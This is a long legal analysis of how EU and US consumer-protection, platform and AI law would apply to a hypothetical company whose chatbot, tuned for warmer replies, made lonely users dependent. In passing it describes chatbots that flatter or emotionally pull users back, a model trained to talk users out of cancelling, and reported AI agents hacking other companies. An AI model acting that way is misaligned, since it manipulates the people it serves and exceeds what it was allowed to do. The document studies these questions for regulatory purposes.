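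If authorities treated dependence in the same way, a company that had never broken down its return rate by group might not count as exploiting anyone, but it could once its managers had seen the breakdown and ignored it. Companies would then have a reason not to analyse the data. The foreseeability test partly removes that reason, because it depends on what the provider could have known.

The guidance on children has a similar ambiguity. One example is a system that simulates human emotional responses and so fosters unhealthy attachment in children. Nothing in the example suggests that anyone planned the attachment. Yet the Commission then calls this and other examples "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features", and contrasts them with legitimate efforts to engage users. A company whose chatbot developed clingy behavior in training would quote the word "deliberate". The authority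 would reply that the Act covers "the objective, or the effect", and that the Commission's guidelines cannot narrow the Act.

### The argument that the bans are too narrow

Critics object that the list in point (b) covers people's characteristics but overlooks how a product affects them. Galli and Novelli argue that the Act mostly follows the traditional view of vulnerability as a trait or state of certain people. In their view, it fails to recognise that everyone who interacts with AI is vulnerable to some degree, depending on how the system is designed and used. The emergent vulnerability that Teo and colleagues describe would be an example of vulnerability that depends on design and use. Galli and Novelli suggest that authorities and courts could address this without new legislation by reading "specific social situation" to include a person's relationship with an AI system.

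The Act's wording leaves some room for the argument that reliance on AI makes users vulnerable. It refers to a "social or economic situation", while the Commission usually writes "socio-economic", as if the two adjectives described one thing. In ordinary language, someone who talks only to a chatbot is certainly in a social situation, and one that most people do not share. But the Act also requires the situation to be "specific". If every user is vulnerable, the Act's list of vulnerabilities no longer distinguishes anyone, and it's hard to see why the legislators included one. The argument would be easier to defend if it covered only people who already rely heavily on a system.

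In response to the charge that lonely people are left unprotected, the European Commission says that exploiting their loneliness may still violate point (a). That ban has no list of protected groups and can apply to techniques that take advantage of any weakness. This is a fair answer, but an authority that relies on point (a) has more to prove. It has to show a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique and an impaired ability to make informed decisions, neither of which it would need to show for a child under point (b). The Commission also notes that other EU laws still apply, including consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm.

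The EU has since amended Article 5, but it left points (a) and (b) unchanged and did not address these complaints. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and these have applied since 2 December 2026. The new bans explicitly cover results that a provider did not intend. A provider breaks them if the system's design or training makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

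A company accused under point (a) could argue that legislators evidently know how to write a rule for unintended outcomes but did not write one for manipulation. An authority could reply that the word "effect" already covers unintended outcomes, and that the amendment responded to the spread of "nudification" apps, not to doubts about the older bans. That reply is reasonable on distortion but weaker on technique, because point (a) still contains the word "purposefully" and the new bans have nothing like it.

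### The case against the invented company

Suppose an authority brings a case over the update that raised the 30-day return rate of 100,000 lonely or anxious users from 50% to 90%. Under point (b), the case would fail quickly for most of the adults, since loneliness is not a listed vulnerability and anxiety counts only if it amounts to a disability. The authority would need to find users who are children, have a long-term mental illness or belong to another protected group, and show that the warmer replies exploited their vulnerability.

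The company's lack of intent would probably not protect it under point (a) if the Court of Justice accepted the Commission's reading. The monthly test selected the warmer replies for their effect on behaviour, and the company had no measures to detect or reduce dependence. It would have a better defence if it had screened each version for signs of dependence and offered users an easy way to make the replies more neutral, because the same update might then count as incidental.

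Distortion would be harder to prove. The test is good evidence that the replies changed the behaviour of 40,000 people, but those who came back because they liked the kinder chatbot may have made a good decision. The authority would need to show that the warmer replies left some of these people unable to decide freely, for example with evidence that they had tried to cut down and failed.

The case would be most likely to fail on harm. Nobody measured whether the returning users slept less, lost friends or became depressed, and the authority would have to show that the update, rather than their earlier loneliness, caused any such harm. It could rely on likely harm instead if research showed that such replies tend to cause serious harm in similar people. Without that research or individual cases, it would have proved only that a company made its product more attractive to lonely people, which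 Article 5 does not prohibit.

The case might succeed if 5,000 of the returning users were 15-year-olds who now talked to the chatbot late into the night, because the authority could then use point (b). It would not have to prove that their ability to make informed decisions was impaired, and it could rely on the Commission's view that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. It would still need evidence of significant harm, but the Commission already recognises lost sleep and time away from friends among the consequences for that age group.

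### Who enforces the bans, and what they have done

The 2026 amendment also changed who would handle the case. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude fit that description. The Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If the invented company had built its chatbot on another firm's model, a national market surveillance authority would normally handle the case. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

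Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The invented company could be fined up to €140 million if its turnover were €2 billion, and up to €35 million if its turnover were €200 million. The AI Office has five years to impose a penalty. If an infringement is continuing, the five years start only when it stops, which helps when the harm takes years to appear.

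The Office can also close a case by making a company's promises binding. The invented company might offer to test for dependence before every release, which would help users sooner than a long court case would. But the Court of Justice would then not get the chance to decide what "purposefully" means.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the Commission announced that enforcement would start in August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office was to gain 38 staff to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. In October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI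 and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, and added that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered this. Neither the requests nor the reported investigation concerned users' dependence on a chatbot. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the companies' names and any penalties, so any ruling it made on dependence would be public.

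## What EU consumer and platform law requires

An authority that could not prove significant harm under the AI Act might still win a case under consumer law. The main statute is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which governs how traders treat consumers before, during and after a transaction. It applies to any trader that targets people in the EU. Member states have written it into national law, which their courts and consumer authorities enforce.

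The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add rules on addictive design. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal, so the Directive remains the law.

### What makes a practice unfair

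The Directive covers any "commercial practice", which means anything a trader does or fails to do in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Digital services are products, so sending existing users a new version of a chatbot should qualify. The invented company might object that friendly replies are the product, and that the Directive does not regulate how pleasant a product may be. An authority can avoid much of that argument by challenging how the company chose its versions rather than challenging individual replies.

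Under the Directive's general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that business. The clause is both an effect-based rule and a likelihood rule, and its test for distortion is close to the one in the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

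Misleading and aggressive practices are unfair without separate proof that the trader lacked diligence. A trader misleads by giving false information, or by omitting information the average consumer needs, in a way likely to change the consumer's decision. This rule fits sycophancy less well than the AI Act's rule on deception does, because the Directive mainly covers information about the trader and the product, such as the product's risks and likely results, rather than information about a user's own plans. An authority could more easily challenge an advertisement promising frank advice. The company's silence about how it selects replies might also be easier to challenge, if the authority could show that users would have acted differently had they known.

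The rules on aggressive practices are closer to the problem. They cover harassment, coercion and "undue influence" that significantly impairs people's freedom of choice or conduct, so they can protect someone who knows that they use a chatbot too much. But undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. In *Orange Polska* (C-628/17), a 2019 case about customers who had to sign a phone contract while the courier waited, the Court of Justice looked for active conduct that conditions the consumer's will through pressure. A chatbot that pleads with a user not to log off might meet that test, but it's hard to see how one that is simply kind every day would.

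### Liability for an honest mistake

The invented company could not defend itself by saying that it meant no harm. In *UPC* (C-388/13, 2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had already paid for. He timed his cancellation by that date and had to pay for service he no longer needed. The clerical error affected one customer and involved a small sum, but the Court of Justice still treated it as a misleading practice. The Court considered it irrelevant that the company had acted unintentionally or that the customer could have found the right date himself.

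The Directive's enforcement provisions also require that national courts and authorities be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. An authority seeking such an order therefore need not prove any of the four states of mind in the invented example, although carelessness can still matter under the general clause's diligence requirement. Knowledge can matter too, because one factor in deciding whether influence was undue is whether the trader exploited a grave misfortune "of which the trader is aware".

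*UPC* is a limited precedent for dependence. The date the company gave was false on its face, so nobody had to ask whether the customer's judgment was impaired. Under *UPC*, a company cannot excuse itself by showing that it lacked intent, but the authority must still prove every other element of the infringement.

### Whose decisions count

A court normally asks how the practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Such a person seems unlikely to become dependent on an AI. But in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), a 2024 case, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the competition authority thought the presentation led customers to believe they needed both. The Court held that presenting the two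 products together is not automatically unfair, so an authority has to examine its effect in the circumstances. The Court focused on how customers decide rather than what the lender wanted, which is consistent with *UPC*.

Under the judgment, an authority that has found such a practice unfair may also require the trader to give customers time to reflect between signing the two contracts, if no milder measure would work as well. An enforced pause in long conversations would be a loosely similar remedy.

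A different test applies if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the court judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. Loneliness is not a listed cause, but in its 2021 guidance on the Directive the Commission treats the list as illustrative and accepts that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation. This is broader than the Commission's reading of the AI Act, under which loneliness is too common to count. The 2021 guidance does not bind the courts either.

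### Whether staying in a conversation is a transactional decision

The Directive protects economic behaviour, so an authority must identify a "transactional decision" that the practice changed. The term covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or give it up, or to exercise a contractual right. Renewing a subscription is plainly a transactional decision, but it is less clear that sending another message to a free chatbot is one.

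The Court of Justice interpreted "transactional decision" broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12), a 2013 case about a supermarket that advertised a cheap laptop which a customer then could not get in the shop. It held that deciding to enter the shop counted because it was directly related to deciding whether to buy. The Commission's 2021 guidance extends the term to continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed.

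Treating continued use of a chatbot as a decision covered by the Directive is easiest to defend when the company makes money from users' attention. If the chatbot shows advertisements, each extra exchange has some value to the company. If it offers a subscription when the free messages run out, staying in the conversation resembles entering a shop. A free chatbot with neither is a weaker case, although its user still decides each day whether to keep using it, and the company may profit from the data. Dependence is harder to fit under the Directive because the test concerns decisions, and dependence is less a single decision than a habit that has crowded out others.

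The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform regulation, argues more generally that rules about individual decisions are not enough to deal with practices such as endless scrolling, which shape people's behaviour and goals over time. An authority can partly answer this criticism by treating the renewal of a subscription, or the failure to cancel it, as a decision that reflects months of influence.

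### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Those decisions need not be economic, and the wording does not require intent.

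Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is much narrower than its wording suggests. It does not apply to practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law, which excludes much of what companies do to consumers. If staying in a conversation is a transactional decision, the Directive governs attempts to prolong it, so Article 25 does not apply. Otherwise, Article 25 may apply, but only on a platform.

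For the purposes of Article 25, a platform is a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, as a social network does. A standalone chatbot that answers one person in private is not a platform, however many people use it, so the invented company's general assistant would fall outside the article. A chatbot built into a social network is more likely to be covered, as is a companion app on which users publish characters for one another, though some small companies are exempt.

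The Act's systemic-risk duties might cover the invented chatbot if it were larger and a different kind of service. They apply to designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess how the design and functioning of their services, including their algorithms, could foreseeably damage public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. A chatbot that searches the web could conceivably qualify as a search engine, but the invented one has only 10 million users in total, so it could not reach the threshold.

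These duties suit dependence that no one designed unusually well, because they concern what a company failed to look for, and a regulator does not have to trace anyone's depression to a particular feature.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission is testing that approach against TikTok. It opened proceedings in February 2024, and in its preliminary findings of February 2026 it objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the EU's plans, lists the same features without naming TikTok. According to the Commission, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. The Commission also found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and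 suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service.

The case is the closest EU law has come to a ruling on dependence that arises from optimisation. TikTok's recommendation system learns what keeps each person watching, much as the invented company's monthly test identifies what brings people back. Under its theory, the Commission does not have to show that anyone at TikTok wanted compulsive users.

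This remains a theory, and 张 still described the finding as preliminary in November 2026. TikTok rejected the findings, and a company in its position can inspect the Commission's file and reply before any decision. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission could instead accept binding commitments from TikTok and close the case without a fine. It is looking at similar design questions in proceedings against Snapchat, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

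### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The new proposal would keep the substance of the 2005 Directive and add a chapter of specific duties. Breaching any of these duties would automatically count as unfair. The Commission's stated reasons include inconsistent national rules and risks to consumers' finances and their mental and physical well-being. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that no EU legislative text had used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions before this proposal and September's KIDS Act proposal, which concerns minors.

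Article 3(3) would make continued use of a service a transactional decision. Four academic lawyers welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) as a clarification of how the Directive's interpretation has already developed. An authority would no longer need to make the argument about midnight messages. The change could also further narrow the scope of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. References to the old Directive would become references to the new law, so the exclusion in Article 25 would then cover attempts to keep consumers using a service.

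Article 5(3) would rewrite the vulnerability test to cover disability, age, credulity, or a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to the blog, the last phrase comes from the Directive's existing rules on aggressive practices. Recent bereavement would seem to fit this test, unlike the AI Act's closed list.

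The academic lawyers read this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, is less satisfied, arguing in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such weaknesses from behaviour. Who is protected depends largely on how "such gravity" is interpreted. A person who has spoken to nobody but a chatbot for six months probably meets that threshold, while someone who feels lonely on Sunday evenings probably does not, even though the same warm replies may be drawing both in.

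Article 10 would prohibit traders from running interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour. It resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would bind every trader with an online interface, including the maker of a standalone chatbot. An authority would also have less to prove, because the interface would only need to be likely to have these effects.

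A blacklist of ten dark patterns would accompany this general rule. They include fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An authority would not have to show that a listed pattern had any distorting effect. The Commission could extend the list without new legislation, perhaps to the emotional appeals that audits have found companion apps making to users who are saying goodbye. Sibony and colleagues support that power and would extend it to the offline blacklist. They also point to a ban on using design to get around the new duties.

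### The off switch

Article 17 comes closest to covering undesigned dependence. It would require services to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. The draft that 张 describes covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to encourage continued interaction. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, the duty applies to features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". If the final text keeps "reasonably foreseen", a company could not avoid the duty by showing that nobody designed the effect, but it would only have to let users turn the feature off.

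In early 2025, Commission officials were examining whether to go further and have addictive features disabled by default, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The impact assessment rejected that option for all users, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this hard to accept and compares the result to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate and then blamed on the law. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in. That figure excludes respondents who opposed action, and consultation respondents are not a representative sample of the public.

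The Commission has a point about people who enjoy these features and can stop whenever they like. A chatbot that became curt overnight would disappoint many users to protect a few. But dependence, by definition, involves difficulty in cutting back, so dependent users are the least able to use a switch. It may help someone who sets it in advance, while calm. It is much less likely to help someone who has not yet noticed the habit, and that person's protection depends on the default setting.

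Domínguez de Olazábal also notes that some features covered by Article 17 might already be unlawful under the general ban on unfair practices or under Article 10, and that a company might cite its off switch as a defence. The proposal does not make clear how these provisions relate. The sensible reading is that an off switch satisfies Article 17 but is only one piece of evidence under the other provisions, since a trader can still manipulate people who never use the switch.

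### Whether the EU needs a new law

Industry groups had opposed any new act. *Digital fairness* (2025), by the technology companies' association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that a new act would merely duplicate consumer law because that law's broad principles already adapt to new practices. Apple, Google and TikTok made similar submissions, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

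They are partly right, as *UPC* and the 2021 guidance show. But a principle that covers a practice may still be hard to enforce. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found that applying the Directive to digital addiction would need case-by-case analysis, and that the lack of specific provisions could cause legal uncertainty. The review also considered product safety law, which would help only if courts interpreted it to cover consumers' time and mental health. EDRi (2026) objected before the proposal appeared that the existing rules predate self-learning optimisation and contain no general duty to design services that respect people's autonomy.

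ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, raises a more fundamental objection. It calls addictive design a made-up category, because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause it. It adds that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use leaves open whether books and television are addictive too. Consumer law has never required a trader's victims to be ill, so the lack of a diagnosis does not settle the question. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. "Excessive" could mean that users spend an hour a day with a chatbot, that they have tried and failed to stop, or that they have lost touch with friends, and the company needs to know which of these it should worry about.

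The Commission's figures suggest that it takes lost time seriously. According to 张, it estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of their time, against recurring costs to companies of €678 million. Those totals cover everything from subscription traps to dark patterns, so they do not show the value of an off switch for chatbots.

### Whether a learned reply is part of an interface

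Article 10 would cover the warmth of the invented company's model only if the model's conversational behaviour counts as part of the "interface". The word suggests buttons, menus and boxes, and most of the examples on the blacklist are of that kind. A company could argue that the model's replies are content, like the articles on a newspaper's website, and that no designer wrote them.

The Digital Services Act points towards a wider meaning. It defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and if courts carried that definition over, a model running inside an app would be hard to exclude. "Operating" an interface is also enough, so a company need not have designed each reply. With a chatbot, people often control the service through the conversation. If a user asks to cancel their subscription and the model has learned to answer with three reasons to stay, the reply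 has the same effect as an obstructive cancellation menu. It would be strange if the law treated the two differently because a programmer wrote one and training produced the other.

General warmth has no such counterpart among menus and buttons. A friendly tone does not obstruct any particular choice, although it may make leaving harder over time. An authority would cite the mention of AI interactions in Article 17 as proof that the drafters expected traders to be responsible for how their AI behaves. The company would reply that the drafters dealt with such behaviour separately because Article 10 did not cover it.

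The off switch is also harder to build when the behaviour is learned. A programmer can disable autoplay by changing a setting, but a model's warmth runs through all its answers. The company could offer a plainer mode by giving the model standing instructions or by keeping a separately trained version. It would then need to test whether the plainer mode made it easier for users to stop.

### The invented company under both laws

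| Rule | Status | What an authority would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| General clause of the 2005 Directive | In force | Lack of professional diligence, and actual or likely distortion of an economic decision |
| Aggressive practices under the same Directive | In force | Harassment, coercion or undue influence likely to change an economic decision by significantly impairing freedom of choice |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force, for platforms | An interface that deceives, manipulates or impairs free and informed decisions, outside consumer and data protection law |
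| Digital Services Act, systemic-risk duties | In force, for designated services with at least 45 million EU users | Inadequate assessment or reduction of the risk |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or distort economic behaviour |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | A feature that encourages compulsive or excessive use, and no way to turn it off |

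Under current law, the authority would rely on the general clause. It could argue that a diligent company would have checked how its monthly updates affected anxious or isolated users before releasing them. The argument is strong if competitors run such checks. If none do, the authority would have to persuade a court that good faith requires them anyway.

Material distortion would again depend on whose behaviour counts, since the average user barely changed. If a court accepted the 100,000 lonely or anxious people as a vulnerable group, it would find that, of every 100, 50 would have come back anyway, 40 came back because of the update and 10 stayed away. The Directive's preamble states that the average-consumer test is not statistical, so the court could well regard a shift of that size as typical, even if the company argued from these figures that the average member of the group was unaffected.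 As under the AI Act, the authority would still have to show that some of these people could no longer decide freely.

The authority would do best to start with subscribers. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 users pay €20 a month, and some of them tell the authority that they have tried to cancel and could not bring themselves to do it. Each renewal is a transactional decision under any interpretation of the term, and the authority would not have to prove depression or lost sleep. A complaint from someone on the free version would involve the same replies and perhaps the same distress, but the authority would also have to show that continuing to use a free service is a transactional decision.

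The proposal would remove that difference. It would also let the Commission investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In coordinated cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. These changes would apply twelve months after the law entered into force.

Article 17 would then give the authority its simplest case, because the authority would not have to prove that anyone's decision was distorted. It would have to show that the warmer replies are among the AI interactions the article covers, that they encourage compulsive or excessive use, and that users could not turn them off. The company could comply by adding a switch. If a tenth of the 40,000 people whom the update brought back used it, the other 36,000 would keep talking to the warmer version, and Article 17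 would not require the company to do anything more for them.

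## What US consumer-protection law requires

The main US consumer-protection rule, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, is much shorter than its EU counterparts. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and leaves the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts to decide which practices those are. Consumers cannot sue under section 5, but most states have similar laws that their attorneys general, and often consumers, can enforce.

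US consumer-protection law does not exempt AI products. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy think tank, points to FTC cases against companies such as DoNotPay that misrepresented what their AI could do. FTC commissioner Mark Meador (2025) called chatbots "products like any other".

A practice breaks section 5 if it is either deceptive or unfair. The FTC does not have to prove intent in either case, although a company's state of mind can matter when the agency asks for money.

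### Deceptive claims and silences

A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. A company that sincerely believes a false claim can still break the rule, because the test concerns the claim's likely effect on its audience. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

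The FTC's case is easiest when a company has broken a specific promise. If the hypothetical company advertised that it never selects replies to bring people back, its own monthly test would prove the claim false, and the FTC would not need to show that any user had become dependent.

Silence is harder to challenge as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered a manufacturer's failure to warn adequately that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors' tanks and burn the driver. The FTC decided that this silence was not deceptive, because it did not make anything the company had said misleading. But it found the silence unfair, because the burns were severe and a warning would have cost little, even though accidents were very rare. A chatbot company that has never described how it chooses its replies could make the same defence against a charge of deception, but it would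 still have to answer a charge of unfairness.

### Unfairness and the three problems with dependence

Congress added the unfairness test to the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can therefore meet the injury requirement when substantial injury is likely, even if none has occurred yet.

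In *Orkin* (1988), a pest-control company raised fees that its contracts with more than 200,000 customers had fixed for life. Orkin argued that it had acted in good faith on legal advice. The appeals court still upheld the finding of unfairness, because the test concerns injury to consumers, not the company's state of mind. The invented company would therefore gain little by showing that nobody there wanted dependent users. It would do better to argue that one of the three parts of the test is not met.

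**Injury.** Most unfairness cases concern lost money or risks to health. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough. A user's distress when a chatbot is unavailable would probably fall short, but depression or chronic insomnia could count as an injury to health. A small harm to many people can be substantial, though someone still has to show that each person suffered a kind of harm that counts. Under the European Commission's stricter reading of the AI Act, trivial harms do not add up.

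**Avoidability.** Courts consider whether consumers had reason to expect the injury and the means to avoid it. The company would point out that nobody has to open its app and anyone can delete it in seconds. The FTC could answer that users didn't know of any reason to leave until they already found it hard to do so. That answer works for someone who has repeatedly tried to cut down, but not for someone who knew the risk, could have stopped and preferred to carry on. The two may have identical usage records, so the FTC would need evidence of failed attempts to stop.

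**Benefits.** In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak wrote that chatbots undoubtedly have the potential for beneficial uses in countless contexts. According to *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 briefing from GAO, Congress's audit agency, nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Some of them may have had nobody else to ask. But the test weighs the benefits of the challenged practice, not of chatbots in general. If a company could screen new versions for dependence and still keep its helpful replies, releasing those versions unscreened saves it some money but brings users little benefit. The company has a stronger argument if the only remedy is to make the chatbot less warm toward all users.

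### What the dark-pattern cases rested on

The FTC has already applied section 5 to interface design. In 2022, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that a confusing button layout meant players could be charged for items with a single press, even when they were trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview something. Epic had received more than a million complaints about wrongful charges, and its own employees had raised concerns.

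In Amazon's case, the FTC alleged that the company enrolled people in its Prime subscription service without their consent and then obstructed them when they tried to leave. Cancelling took at least six clicks over four pages, a process Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Someone at Amazon wrote in an internal message that driving subscriptions was "a bit of a shady world". In September 2025, during the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds without admitting wrongdoing.

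In both cases the FTC could show a court the screens and count the charges. A screenshot can't show warmth that built up over six months of conversation. The injury was also simpler, because people had paid for things they had not agreed to buy. A dependent subscriber has usually agreed to the charge and received the service.

A separate settlement with Epic is closer to the problem of dependence. Alongside a children's privacy claim, the FTC alleged that Epic acted unfairly by leaving voice and text chat on by default, which exposed children and teenagers to bullying and harassment by strangers. The settlement required Epic to turn chat off by default for them. The injury was largely psychological and resulted from a product setting, though other players inflicted it and the victims were young.

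The internal messages mattered even though section 5 does not require intent, because they helped show what the designs did to customers and because a company's knowledge affects what it has to pay. The FTC also sued Amazon under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 statute on online subscriptions, which allows civil penalties if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. A first violation of section 5 alone carries no civil penalty. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management*, the FTC must also win an administrative order before it can seek refunds in cases that rest only on section 5, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that caused dependence through carelessness might therefore have to change its product without refunding anyone.

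### California's definition of a dark pattern

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of" impairing people's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Despite the word "designed", intent is only one factor under the state's regulations. If a business did not mean to impair choice but knows that its interface does so and leaves it in place, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance of the effect also counts against the business.

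That last provision removes an incentive not to investigate, which the European Commission's examples under the AI Act leave partly in place. A company that refused to break down its return rate by group, for fear of what it would find, would strengthen the case against itself. The provision covers ordinary carelessness less clearly, since a company that had never thought to check was not deliberately ignorant.

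However, the definition mainly determines whether people have validly consented to the use of their personal data and whether they can easily exercise their privacy rights. If a chatbot coaxed a lonely user into letting the company sell their conversations, the consent might be invalid, but the law would not prevent the chatbot from being so warm that the user could not stop using it.

### Inquiries and complaints about companion apps

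In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' harm to children and teenagers. It used a power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, but the *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires much of the evidence an unfairness case would need, including A/B tests, users' complaints and concerns that employees had raised. The order defines AI companions broadly enough to include general assistants, and its definition of negative impacts includes those of "extended or excessive use". Companies must also describe features that are designed to lengthen conversations or that "did or are likely to" lengthen them, so a feature's effect is enough to bring it within the order.

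The order also requires companies to report the 95th percentile of users' daily time with a chatbot, which is more revealing than an average. But that figure might barely change if only 1% of users began spending much more time with the chatbot. The order requires breakdowns by age but not by loneliness or mental health, so a company could answer fully without identifying the 100,000 people in the invented example.

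The FTC had apparently published no findings from this study by early December 2026. Reports from such studies often take years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Advocacy groups have asked for enforcement in the meantime. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project complained to the FTC that the companion app Replika used deceptive marketing and encouraged emotional dependence. That June, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as licensed therapists. The second complaint is easier to prove, because falsely claiming to hold a licence is deceptive whether or not anyone becomes attached. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) still listed an FTC complaint among the legal pressures on companion apps in August 2026. The FTC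 does not have to act on such complaints, and it has apparently not brought a case in response to either of these two.

State authorities have gone further with Character.AI, whose parent company, Character Technologies, is now bankrupt. Several states began investigating it after a wrongful-death lawsuit in 2024 and found potential consumer-protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of the business. They warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's restrictions on minors' access, which were voluntary and therefore easier to undo than a binding order.

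The FTC has also opened a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). It concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices, but the first reports did not identify the conduct at issue (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Those reports do not connect the investigation to dependence.

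### Undisclosed objectives and state law

The FTC's current leaders are reluctant to write general rules for AI. Meador told Miller and Kowarski (2025) that the potential harm to children from chatbots was "particularly acute", but opposed regulating a whole industry in advance. The agency's main recent initiative addresses a different concern. In July 2026, it proposed a policy statement under which AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026).

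The reasoning could extend to flattery. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC believes that consumers expect accurate, objective and useful answers, and that a company may deceive them by intentionally designing a system to pursue another objective. A company that selects flattering replies because they bring users back more often is arguably designing its system that way. The law firm Steptoe (2026) advises companies to consider whether their public claims about accuracy match what their models are designed to optimise.

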